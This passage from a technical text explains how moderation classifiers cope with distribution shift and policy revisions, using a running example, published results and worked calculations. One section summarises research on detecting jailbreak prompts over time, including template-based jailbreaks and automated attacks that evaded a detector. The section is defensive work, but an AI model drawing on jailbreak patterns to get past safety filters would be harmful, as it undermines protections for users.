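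They tested the method on three image datasets by changing 30 to 50% of the training labels and keeping 1,000 correctly labelled images as the deployment set. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they replaced 40% of the labels with random wrong ones. Importance weighting on the raw images reached 44.3% accuracy. Weights from a fixed, previously trained network raised this to 76.4%, and dynamic weights raised it to 80.4%.

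The gain was much smaller when only the class shares changed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Fang and colleagues made some classes 200 times as common as others in training and used ten labelled images per class as the deployment set. Dynamic weighting was 81.4% accurate, compared with 79.1% without weights and 80.2% with the true weights. The standard deviations were between 1 and 2 points, so this is little evidence that the learned weights were better than the true ones.

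Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, made the method much faster. The 2020 version solves a full optimisation problem for every batch, although the next update to the classifier makes the solution out of date. The new version stores each example's weight and usually improves it by a single small step. Developers can also choose among four measures of how well the weighted source data match the deployment data. The version based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, had the highest accuracy on all three datasets below. In each case, 40% of the training labels were randomly wrong:

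| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled set only | 48.1% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| All source examples, equal weights | 62.9% | 38.7% | 57.7% |
| Random weights | 82.7% | 53.6% | not reported |
| Dynamic weighting, 2020 version | 85.4% | 61.4% | too slow to complete |
| Accelerated version, Kullback–Leibler | 87.1% | 63.4% | 65.9% |

The correctly labelled set had 1,000 images for the CIFAR datasets and 20,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. On ImageNet, one pass through the training data took 5.7 hours with the 2020 version and about 16 minutes with the new one. When the correctly labelled set for CIFAR-10 had only ten images, the new version was still 86.1% accurate, while the 2020 version's accuracy fell to 61.0%.

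These results probably overstate how well the method would handle a revised policy. On CIFAR-10, random weights, which contain no information about deployment, provided about four fifths of the improvement over equal weights. Also, when 40% of labels are randomly wrong among ten classes, the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image, at 60% compared with about 4% for each wrong label. The best rule for the noisy labels is therefore also the best rule for the correct ones, and the main difficulty is stopping the network from memorising individual errors. In Stage 2 of the running example, by contrast, the most common label for borderline messages changes from safe to unsafe, and ten deployment labels would provide very little evidence of that change.

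None of the experiments used text, and Fang and colleagues list language processing and gradual concept drift as future work. They also note that researchers usually test importance weighting on controlled shifts, where it is feasible to get reliable weights.

### Reweighting by group

A developer who doesn't know the deployment distribution can instead prepare for an unfavourable one. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, give the general form of this approach. Divide the source data into groups, let R_g(*h*) be the average loss of rule *h* on group *g*, and choose the rule that minimises

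max over π of Σ π(*g*) R_g(*h*)

where π is any set of group shares that adds up to 1. The worst choice of π puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the chosen rule is the one whose worst group does best. In practice, training alternates between giving more weight to groups with high losses and updating the classifier on the weighted examples.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Zhang and colleagues describe an image classifier whose error averages about 24% but reaches 80% for some classes. Preparing for every possible set of class shares π can be too pessimistic, so they consider only shares within a set distance of those in the source data. They tested this approach on images.

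Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the worst-group method to groups that the developer defines. The WILDS benchmark made Civil Comments a standard test of it, with groups based on whether a comment is toxic and which identity it mentions. The test checks whether a classifier has learned to treat the mention of a religion or an ethnic group as a sign of toxicity because the two often occur together in the training data. Giving more weight to harmless comments that mention these identities can correct this error. The labels come from the same annotation process throughout, so the change is in group shares, not in the rule for toxicity.

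When the correct labels change, a group-robust rule can succeed or fail by luck. Suppose the developer in the running example divides the source messages into two groups, safe and unsafe. Blocking only C gives error rates of 43% on unsafe messages and 0.6% on safe ones. Blocking both B and C changes these to 7% and 29%. The second rule has the lower worst-group error, so the developer would choose it before any policy revision.

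The group-robust rule happens to be the right rule in Stage 2, where its error rate is 0.113. In Stage 1 its error rate is 0.413, almost four times the old rule's. If the company had instead revised its policy to permit all borderline messages, the group-robust rule would still block them, and its error rate would be 0.513, compared with 0.013 for the old rule.

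## Feature mapping: making source and deployment data look alike

Feature mapping changes the vectors that the classifier reads so that those from source and deployment messages have nearly the same distribution, whereas reweighting changes only how much each message counts. Matching the distributions reduces the divergence *d* in the upper bound by Ben-David and colleagues, but it can increase λ, the term that depends on deployment labels.

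### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known method is domain-adversarial training. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, build one network from three parts. A feature extractor turns each message into a vector, a label head predicts from the vector whether the message is unsafe, and a domain head predicts whether it came from the source or from deployment. Training repeats these steps:

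1. Draw a labelled source message and an unlabelled deployment message, and compute both vectors.
2. Compute the label head's loss, L_y, on the source message.
3. Compute the domain head's loss, L_d, on both messages.
4. Adjust the label head to reduce L_y and the domain head to reduce L_d.
5. Adjust the feature extractor to reduce L_y and *increase* L_d.

Step 5 makes the method adversarial, because the extractor's updates work against the domain head's. If θ stands for the extractor's parameters, μ for the step size and α for the weight that the developer gives to alignment, the update is

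θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − α ∂L_d/∂θ)

If the sign in the brackets were plus, the extractor would make the two kinds of message easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues produce the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain head. The layer passes vectors forward unchanged and reverses the sign of the gradient during the backward pass, so standard training software can run all the updates together. An earlier version of the layer, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), multiplies the gradient by −α. The developer discards the domain head after training.

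In a toy experiment, Ganin and colleagues trained networks on 300 labelled points that formed two interlocking crescents. They made a second sample, rotated it by 35° and removed its labels. A standard network did not fully adapt to the rotated points, while the adversarial network classified every point in both samples correctly. Rotating the points left their labels unchanged, unlike a policy revision, which changes the labels of points that haven't moved.

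### Matching covariances and transport distances

Other methods replace the domain head with a direct measure of the distance between source and deployment features. Covariance matching penalises differences between their covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how features vary together. If types A, B and C have positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the variance is 0.45 in the source data and 0.41 in deployment, so the penalty would be small. Distributions with equal covariances can still have different averages or differ in other ways.

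The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement, measured as mass times distance, that turns one distribution into the other, as with the heaps of sand described earlier. A network can estimate it with a critic, which gives each vector a score. Training the critic maximises the difference between the average source score and the average deployment score, with a limit on how fast the score can change between nearby vectors. In the running example, a critic that scores A at 0 and both B and C at 1 gives averages of 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is 0.2, which matches the distance calculated earlier. The feature extractor then learns to reduce this difference.

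Any such distance can be a poor guide to whether adaptation is possible. Johansson and colleagues compare two pairs of distributions. In the first pair, the source covers every deployment input, so a learner with enough data could find the right rule under covariate shift. In the second, some deployment inputs never occur in the source. Yet the maximum mean discrepancy, a common distance measure, is smaller for the second pair. Stage 1 of the running example resembles the first pair because the source contains all three types. Ordinary training already finds the best rule there, so alignment cannot improve on it.

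### Merging A and B

If the feature extractor gives ordinary and borderline messages the same vector, that vector makes up 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 of the source data and 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 of deployment traffic, and C makes up 0.1 of both. The two feature distributions are then perfectly aligned, so no domain head could distinguish source from deployment data better than chance.

In Stage 2, the chance that the merged vector is unsafe is

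(0.4 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.80) / 0.9 = 0.453

Since this is below 0.5, the best rule lets the merged vector through and blocks C. This is the same as the old rule, and its error rate is 0.413. Blocking everything would have an error rate of 0.497.

| Lowest possible error | A and B separate | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Stage 1 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Stage 2 | 0.113 | 0.413 |

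Before the policy revision, the merge does not affect the error rate, because the best rule treats A and B alike. Afterwards, the merge raises the error rate by 0.300, and deployment labels cannot undo this increase while the features stay the same. An operator who labelled a million messages would get a precise estimate of 0.453 and still let all the borderline messages through. The operator would have to retrain the feature extractor, which requires the original messages rather than stored vectors.

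Whether domain-adversarial training would produce this merge depends on α. With logarithmic losses, merging raises the label head's lowest possible loss from 0.229 to 0.271, and the domain head's, which is the sum of the source and deployment averages, from 1.341 to 1.386. The merge therefore improves the overall training objective if α exceeds the ratio of the first increase to the second, or about 0.92. Ganin and colleagues used a value of 6 in the crescent experiment, although a suitable value depends on the problem. The threshold is the same in Stages 1 and 2 because neither loss uses deployment labels.

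The merge also breaks an assumption behind the method. MIT's lecture notes justify alignment by assuming that a given vector has the same chance of each label in source and deployment. The notes include an exercise to explain why this follows from covariate shift in the original inputs but, as calculated earlier, it does not follow when A and B share a vector.

### A perfect alignment that reverses the labels

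Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a more extreme example. Each input is a number *x*, and label 1 can stand for "unsafe":

- Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are unsafe.
- Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are unsafe.

The rule "unsafe between −½ and 1½" makes no mistakes on either the source or the deployment data. A mapping that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input leaves both sets spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they align perfectly. But the mapped source inputs are unsafe above ½, while the mapped deployment inputs are unsafe below ½.

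The vector 0.7, for example, comes from the unsafe source input −0.3 and from the safe deployment input 1.7. Whatever label a rule gives this vector, it is wrong in exactly one of the two distributions. The same is true of every other vector, so

ε_S(*h*) + ε_D(*h*) = 1

for every rule *h* on the mapped inputs. A rule with no source errors is wrong about every deployment message. Improving the source error makes the deployment error worse by the same amount.

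Mapping deployment inputs to 2 − *x* instead of *x* − 1 would have worked, because the two sets would still match perfectly and vectors above ½ would be unsafe in both. But we cannot tell from the unlabelled data which mapping is right. Johansson and colleagues make the same point with an example like the earlier one of requests that swap languages. If half of all requests are harmful, features based on language and features based on harmfulness both align perfectly, but only a classifier that uses harmfulness is right in deployment.

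In Zhao and colleagues' example, the source and deployment inputs never overlap, so their labels don't conflict until the mapping creates the conflict. In Stage 2, the labels of borderline messages conflict before any mapping, and merging then removes the information that a new rule would depend on.

### A lower bound on the errors

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every method of this kind:

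ε_S(*h*) + ε_D(*h*) ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y) − d_JS(Z)]²

Here d_JS(Y) is the distance between the source and deployment label shares, and d_JS(Z) is the distance between the two distributions of vectors. The bound holds when d_JS(Y) is at least as large as d_JS(Z). Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. To compute one for distributions P and Q, let M be their average and take the square root of

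½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2.

For the merged features, d_JS(Z) = 0. The unsafe share is 0.167 in the source and 0.503 in Stage 2, which gives d_JS(Y)² = 0.095. The bound is therefore about 0.047. Any rule that uses the merged features has errors that sum to at least 0.077 + 0.413 = 0.490, about ten times the bound.

A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound here. If the vectors have the same distribution in source and deployment, any rule blocks the same share of messages in both. Its error rate in each setting is at least the difference between the share it blocks and the share that is unsafe. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between the unsafe shares, 0.503 − 0.167 = 0.336.

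| Merged features | Zhao and colleagues' bound | Difference in unsafe shares | Lowest actual sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.0008 | 0.036 | 0.190 |
| Stage 2 | 0.047 | 0.336 | 0.490 |

Both bounds depend on a change in label shares. In the counterexample, half of the inputs are unsafe in both distributions, so both bounds are 0 while the actual sum is 1. Zhao and colleagues note this limitation of their own bound. Neither bound would detect a policy revision that permits some messages and bans an equal number of others.

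*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses the bound to call methods that align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ. The bound rules out a perfect result in that case, but a loss of at least 0.047 might be acceptable if alignment reduced other errors by more.

Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks to recognise handwritten and photographed digits from three datasets with different proportions of each digit. In all four tests, deployment accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, although such a decline can have several causes. The experiment also did not involve a change of labelling rule, because the correct name of a digit is the same in every dataset.

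### OpenAI's moderation system

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI moderation classifier that used feature alignment and predicted eight categories of unsafe content. Public datasets offered many labelled examples, but classifiers trained on them performed poorly on OpenAI's traffic. The public texts were usually short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while OpenAI's users sent much longer texts that often contained worked examples for the language model to follow.

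Markov and colleagues therefore trained the classifier to produce similar features for public and production texts. They chose a Wasserstein critic because an ordinary domain head can separate such different texts too easily. When the head assigns a probability near 1 to the correct source of every text, small changes in the features hardly affect its loss, so the extractor receives almost no useful gradient. They kept the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01 and gave alignment a weight of 0.01. They report that this version trained more stably than the original method and performed better on production traffic.

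They tested alignment with three training sets. The first had about 90,000 labelled public texts, the second added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third also added 60,000 labelled production texts. The aligned classifiers received another 100,000 unlabelled production texts. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve on production data, averaged over three training runs. This area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

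| Category | Public | Public, aligned | + synthetic | + synthetic, aligned | + production labels | + production labels, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
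| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| Average | 0.385 | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.533 | 0.713 | 0.728 |

With public data alone, alignment improved every category and raised the average by 0.147. With labelled production data, it raised the average by only 0.015 and slightly worsened three categories. Without alignment, the production labels raised the average from 0.458 to 0.713. Alignment was therefore a useful but much weaker substitute for production labels while they were scarce.

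Some of the differences for rare categories may be due to chance. The validation set had about 5,500 production texts. Only 0.09% of random production texts were labelled as self-harm, so a random set of that size would contain about five, though the developers may have included more.

With the second training set, alignment lowered the score for hateful content from 0.551 to 0.476. Markov and colleagues suspect that when the classifier already had enough suitable data, it could not find features that worked well for both public and production texts. They also warn that public datasets use different categories from OpenAI's. Different definitions of hate may therefore have contributed to the drop, and making the texts look alike does not reconcile them. Markov and colleagues advise using public data early on and warn that it can reduce accuracy once enough properly labelled examples are available.

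To collect those examples, OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The developers scored a large random sample of production texts, then selected some at random, some from those with high scores, and some from those with scores closest to 0.5. They then made the selection more varied.

Markov and colleagues compared this with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public texts and went through three rounds. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were unsafe in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For self-harm the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%. Active learning also improved the classifier more in every category.

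In the running example, selecting messages with scores near 0.5 would pick the borderline ones first, because their score of 0.20 is closer to 0.5 than 0.02 or 0.95. Labeling them under the revised policy would then quickly reveal the change. The new scam described earlier scores 0.02, so only the random selection would find it.

OpenAI also searched for mistakes in its existing labels. The developers split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to check the labels in the other half. They audited a sample of the disagreements and had all the disagreements relabelled if more than 30% of the sample were wrong. This can find isolated errors, but probably not labels that a policy revision has made out of date, because both halves would follow the old rule and the classifiers would agree with those labels.

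### Hate speech across datasets

Feature alignment was already common in sentiment analysis when Sarwar and Murdock wrote their 2021 paper, but they knew of no study that adapted a hate-speech classifier without deployment labels. Sentiment may be easier because "boring" is a criticism of either a film or a book, whereas the abusive terms for one group often have little overlap with those for another. A mapping that removes the words peculiar to each dataset could therefore remove the evidence of hate. The added sentences described earlier instead supplied likely hate terms from the new dataset. This method raised the area under the precision–recall curve by as much as 42% on one dataset of social-media posts, without learning shared features.

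Sarwar and Murdock also cite Karan and Šnajder, who concluded in 2018 that a hate-speech classifier needs some labelled data from the new dataset. Karan and Šnajder used a simple method by Daumé that makes three copies of every feature, one shared, one active only for source messages, and one active only for deployment messages. In Stage 2, a classifier could learn from a few deployment labels that the deployment copy of "borderline" indicates an unsafe message. It would still use the shared features to recognise A and C. This mapping preserves differences between source and deployment data that alignment would remove, and it can express a change of policy because it has labels from both.

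### Aligning within each class

A natural response to the counterexample is to align safe messages with safe messages and unsafe messages with unsafe ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend research in this direction. Ng and colleagues say such methods assume that P(Z|Y) is stable, meaning that the features within each label have the same distribution in source and deployment. This assumption, called *generalized label shift*, allows label shares to change. If a coordinated campaign doubled the number of threats, aligning each label separately would leave the overall feature distributions different, as they should be, and the lower bound would cause no problem.

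The deployment messages have no labels, however, so developers usually have to start with pseudo-labels. In the running example, the old rule gives A and B the pseudo-label "safe" and C the pseudo-label "unsafe". B makes up 33% of the messages with the pseudo-label "safe" in the source and 56% in deployment. Merging A and B would remove that difference and align both classes perfectly. The method would therefore produce the same merged features as before, with an error of 0.413 in Stage 2.

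The problem would be visible with true deployment labels. C makes up 57% of unsafe messages in the source but only 19% in Stage 2, so the distribution of the merged features within the unsafe class is not stable. Assuming a stable distribution is plausible when the same kinds of violation become more or less common, but a policy revision moves messages from one class to the other, which changes what each class contains.

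### Invariant prediction across several sources

A developer with several labelled sources can look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them, instead of aligning inputs. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) divides features into stable and spurious ones. Given the stable features, the chance of each label is the same in every source and in deployment, while the spurious features' relation to the label varies between sources. If one forum's threats mostly concern football and another's mostly concern politics, the topic is spurious and the threatening language is stable.

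Several methods look for stable features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) seeks features for which a single classifier is best in every source. Risk extrapolation (VREx) adds a penalty when a classifier's average loss differs between sources. Wong and colleagues show that these methods can fail when the mix of stable features also changes. In the running example, the rule "block C" has an error of 0.077 on the source data and 0.113 in Stage 1. VREx would penalise this difference, although the rule is the best one in both and the labels have not changed. Their method first reweights the data so that the mix of stable features matches. With the weights calculated earlier, the source error becomes 0.113 and the difference disappears. They prove that, for simple linear models, this removes the spurious features if there are enough varied sources.

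After a policy revision, comparing forums can help only if some of them already used the new rule. Even then, requiring invariance can discard the distinction between A and B that the developer needs. Suppose one labelled forum has the source distribution and another has the Stage 2 distribution. If the three types are kept separate, no single rule is best for both forums, because only the second should block B. If A and B are merged, "block C" is the best rule for both. A version of IRM that measures loss by the error rate would therefore select the merged features, giving an error of 0.413 on the second forum. With a logarithmic loss, no grouping of the three types makes one rule best for both forums, because every grouping contains a vector whose chance of being unsafe differs between them.

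Reddy and colleagues argue that, when a hidden variable affects both inputs and labels, a classifier must learn relationships specific to each source as well as stable ones. Their example is predicting who receives food stamps in the United States, where eligibility rules differ between states. In their simulation, where a hidden variable reversed the overall trend, IRM, VREx and group-robust training all learned the trend in the wrong direction. They also cite a study of 16 real datasets in which models using every available variable predicted better on both familiar and shifted data than models restricted to likely causes of the outcome. For the two forums, the earlier remedy of recording each forum's policy as part of the input would work.

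### Separating stable features from changing ones

More recent methods keep the changing features and try to learn their new meaning. Reddy and colleagues describe work by Eastwood and colleagues that combines stable and changing features to adapt to deployment without labels. A classifier based on the stable features supplies pseudo-labels, which are used to learn how the changing features relate to the label in deployment. On the forum where "umbrella" becomes a word for a drug, prices and delivery instructions could identify many of the sales, and the pseudo-labels would then link "umbrella" to sales.

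This method requires the stable features to keep their relation to the label, and the two kinds of feature to be independent once the label is known. Among genuine sales, for example, posts with a price should be no more likely to contain "umbrella" than posts without a price. Reddy and colleagues note that ordinary training was still competitive on a medical dataset that was not designed for the method. After a policy revision, the pseudo-labels would still follow the old rule.

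Ng and colleagues allow any of these relations to change, but divide the useful features into those that influence the label, those that result from it, and those that help cause these results. In their example of recognising a horse in a picture, the shape of the head helps to determine the label, while a saddle is present because the animal is a horse. The right correction depends on the direction of influence. If only the causes become more or less common, the old classifier remains valid. If the proportions of the labels change but each label's effects look the same, the developer has to adjust the predictions as for label shift. Knowing that a set of features predicts the label well is therefore not enough to choose a correction.

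The assumption about labels is that the labelled sources vary enough to reveal these roles, and that a change in the labelling rule affects some feature that results from the label. The text of a message usually has no such feature, but user reports might provide one. If people learn of a new rule and begin to report borderline messages, their reports would contain information about the new labels that the messages don't.

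## Relabelling: learning the new rule from deployment labels

The new labels can come from the old classifier, from people who apply the current policy, or from a language model that applies it. In the running example, only people or a language model could give borderline messages their new label, because the old classifier never received the revised policy.

### Pseudo-labels and self-training

Self-training means training a classifier on its own pseudo-labels. In Stage 2, the old rule labels every A and B message "safe" and every C message "unsafe". A classifier retrained on these labels learns the same rule, so its error rate stays at 0.413. Repeating the process changes nothing, since each new classifier produces the same labels as the last.

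The retrained classifier also becomes more confident. One in five borderline messages in the source data was unsafe, but the pseudo-labels mark none of them as unsafe, so the score for B falls from 0.20 to 0. An error estimate based on the classifier's own scores would fall from 0.113 to 0. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls this reinforcement of wrong predictions confirmation bias.

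Developers often keep only the pseudo-labels that the classifier is most confident about. A cut-off of 0.9 would keep A and C but discard B, leaving no information about B. A cut-off of 0.75 would keep B's pseudo-labels, four fifths of which would be wrong. *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* (Joo and Klabjan, 2024) attributes the weakness of self-training under shift to this growing gap between confidence and accuracy. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (2021) reports that some classes almost disappeared from the pseudo-labels even when only the inputs had changed.

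Self-training can still help when most pseudo-labels are right. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) gives two conditions for this. Any small group of examples in a class must have a larger set of close neighbours in the same class, and the classifier must learn to give close neighbours the same label. When both hold, a few wrong pseudo-labels have mostly correct ones around them, so training can correct them. A classifier could learn the new meaning of "umbrella" this way, from posts that also contain the old slang word. In Stage 2, 80% of unsafe messages come from B, and the old rule labels all of those safe, so there are too few correctly labelled neighbours to correct the errors.

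### A test on ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested self-training on 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on one month of human-labelled prompts. Each week after that, the latest detector labelled all the new prompts, and they retrained it on everything collected so far. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall was 95.8% without retraining and 99.7% with it. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt also gave 99.7%.

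Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label of a given prompt never changes, so their experiment did not involve concept shift. They attribute the success to the jailbreaks changing slowly. The way they built the dataset probably contributed to this. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combined a harmful request with a template drawn at random from a set of only 76, so many templates reappeared week after week.

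Self-training worked less well with fewer initial human labels or less frequent updates. When the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month, recall at a false-positive rate of 0.3% was 97.3% with weekly self-training and 99.8% with correct labels. With monthly self-training, recall was 95.6%, almost the same as without any retraining. The detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from two automated attack methods absent from its training data.

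Piet and colleagues built a second detector that gathers evidence about new attacks from a source other than the classifier. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the software replaces the harmful request in it with ten other harmful requests and checks whether a language model answers those too. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the software labels the prompt a jailbreak. The detector caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the same two attacks. The method works because a jailbreak has an effect that software can test, but a message that breaks a revised content policy usually has no such effect.

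Self-training can also make a classifier much worse. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports image-recognition tests in which a standard method collapsed in four of eight runs when updates were fast and the proportion of each class kept changing. Its average error on undistorted images afterwards was 67%, compared with 21% for a version that controlled how often the model used each pseudo-label.

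### How many human labels are enough

Suppose the operator knows that the revision affects borderline messages and asks people to label five of them under the new policy. If at least three are unsafe, the operator blocks B. Each B message is unsafe with probability 0.80, so the chance of choosing the wrong side is

0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.0003 + 0.0064 + 0.0512 = 0.058

A wrong choice raises the error rate by 0.300, so the expected error rate after five labels is 0.113 + 0.058 × 0.300 = 0.130. With nine labels, the chance of a wrong choice falls to about 2% and the expected error rate to 0.119. Half of all traffic is borderline, so a random sample would need about 18 messages to include nine B messages.

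This small number of labels is enough in the example only because the operator knows which messages might need a different label, those messages are common, and people mostly agree on how to label them. If any one of these conditions fails, the operator needs many more labels.

If the operator doesn't know which region changed, they have to check many regions. Suppose messages fall into 100 topics, and in each topic 80% of messages deserve the same label. With nine labels per topic, or 900 in total, the majority label would still be wrong in about two topics. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5%, the operator would need 25 labels per topic, or 2,500 in total.

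If the changed messages are rare, most labels go to other messages. When one message in 200 belongs to the changed type, finding nine by random sampling takes about 1,800 labels.

If the new label is disputed, each label carries less information. Suppose B's new chance of being unsafe is 0.55 instead of 0.80. A majority vote then needs about 270 labels to choose the right side 95% of the time. But the wrong choice also adds less to the error rate, only 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.05. An operator can therefore accept less certainty about disputed messages, at least if both kinds of error are equally bad.

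### Choosing which messages to label

Active selection reduces these costs by choosing messages that are likely to be informative, as in OpenAI's moderation system and DriftGuard's hard-mix update. Google has used a similar approach for unsafe advertisements, according to a blog post by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A language model first labels a large pool of examples. Clustering then finds where the examples labelled "safe" and "unsafe" overlap, and experts label only those examples. The post describes a reduction in training data of up to 10,000 times without loss of performance. Some of the saving may come from the experts' more accurate labels rather than from the selection.

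Selected messages no longer represent the traffic. Suppose 90% of the labelled messages in Stage 2 are borderline and 5% each are ordinary and plainly harmful. The unsafe share in the sample is then

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.769

although the true share is 0.503. The operator can correct this with importance weights, which here are 8 for A, 0.556 for B and 2 for C.

Pinterest uses this kind of correction to estimate how often users see content that violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes daily random samples that favour risky and widely viewed items. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

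Messages that the classifier is uncertain about are useful for human labelling but poor for self-training, because the classifier's own labels are least reliable on them. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector on only the most uncertain half of each week's prompts, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. The detector they never retrained had slightly higher recall, at 98.0%.

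### Language models as labellers

A language model can label thousands of messages for the price of a few human labels, but whether those labels help depends on the kind of errors they contain. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably, from systematic errors, which push labels in one direction.

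More labels can compensate for random errors. If a labeller reverses one label in ten at random, the chance that a B message receives the label "unsafe" falls from 0.80 to 0.74. The chance that nine labels give the wrong majority rises from 2% to almost 6%, but a larger sample can lower it again. If the model still applies the old policy to B, however, it will label only 20% of these messages "unsafe", and a larger sample will make the wrong answer look more certain.

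A general test of agreement can easily miss this kind of error. Suppose the revision affects 5% of messages instead of half, and a labeller ignores it. The correct label has changed for 60% of those messages, so the labeller still agrees with the new policy on 1 − 0.05 × 0.60 = 97% of all messages. The test set therefore needs enough messages whose label the revision changed. Its reference labels also have to be correct. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that a language model that repeats human annotators' mistakes will agree with their labels. Agreement between models doesn't establish that their labels are correct either. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), language models agreed with each other more than human annotators did, but they could have been making the same mistakes.

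*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested whether four language models change their verdict on the same text when the rule changes. Under one rule, a text was unsafe if its author intended harm, and under another, if it contained usable instructions for causing harm. When these two rules implied different labels, the models often gave the same verdict for both. On Civil Comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 92% of unsafe comments when a single label combined several kinds of harm, but only 25% of those that were unsafe under the intention rule. Another language model helped produce the reference labels for the separate rules, so the exact figures are uncertain.

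The name of a category can also matter more than its definition. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of three fairly small language models fell by 30 to 55 percentage points when a label's name contradicted its supplied definition. A company that redefines "harassment" but keeps the name might therefore get labels that follow the word's usual meaning.

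Reclaimed slurs, which Michel used as an example of concept shift, are a difficult case for written definitions. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight current moderation systems and general language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the affected community. Over all three slurs, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The annotators judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the community, which may explain some of the disagreement.

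Chance and Chang then added definitions to the prompts. For the guard model ShieldGemma, they added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the statement made the model more lenient without helping it distinguish the two uses. The gap between the average scores did widen slightly in their figures, but the model also became more likely to miss real abuse. Definitions made two of the other language models less accurate.

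Training can make a model rely more on the policy text. *CoPE* (2025) uses 15 to 25 versions of each policy and labels the same content under each version. The same content therefore appears in the training data with opposite labels, and the model can predict them only by using the policy text. *Case as Judge* (2026) instead keeps a library of labelled precedents that moderators can edit.

People still need to check whatever model the operator uses. Pinterest compares its language model with examples labelled by policy experts before relying on the resulting measurements. It repeats the check on fresh examples in case the policy, the content or the model has changed.

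### Regime-Conditional Verification

Once a developer has new labels, retraining the whole classifier is not the only way to use them. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, leave the classifier unchanged and train small probes to predict when its verdict is wrong. Their method, RCV, works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on examples labelled under the operator's policy. Save each verdict and the internal activations from which the classifier produced it.
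2. Divide the examples by verdict into two groups, or "regimes". A "safe" verdict can only be wrong by missing a violation, and an "unsafe" verdict can only be wrong by blocking something harmless.
3. In each group, train a logistic regression on the activations to predict whether the verdict agrees with the policy label.
4. Calibrate each probe on further labelled examples, so that about 70% of the verdicts with a score of 0.7 are correct.
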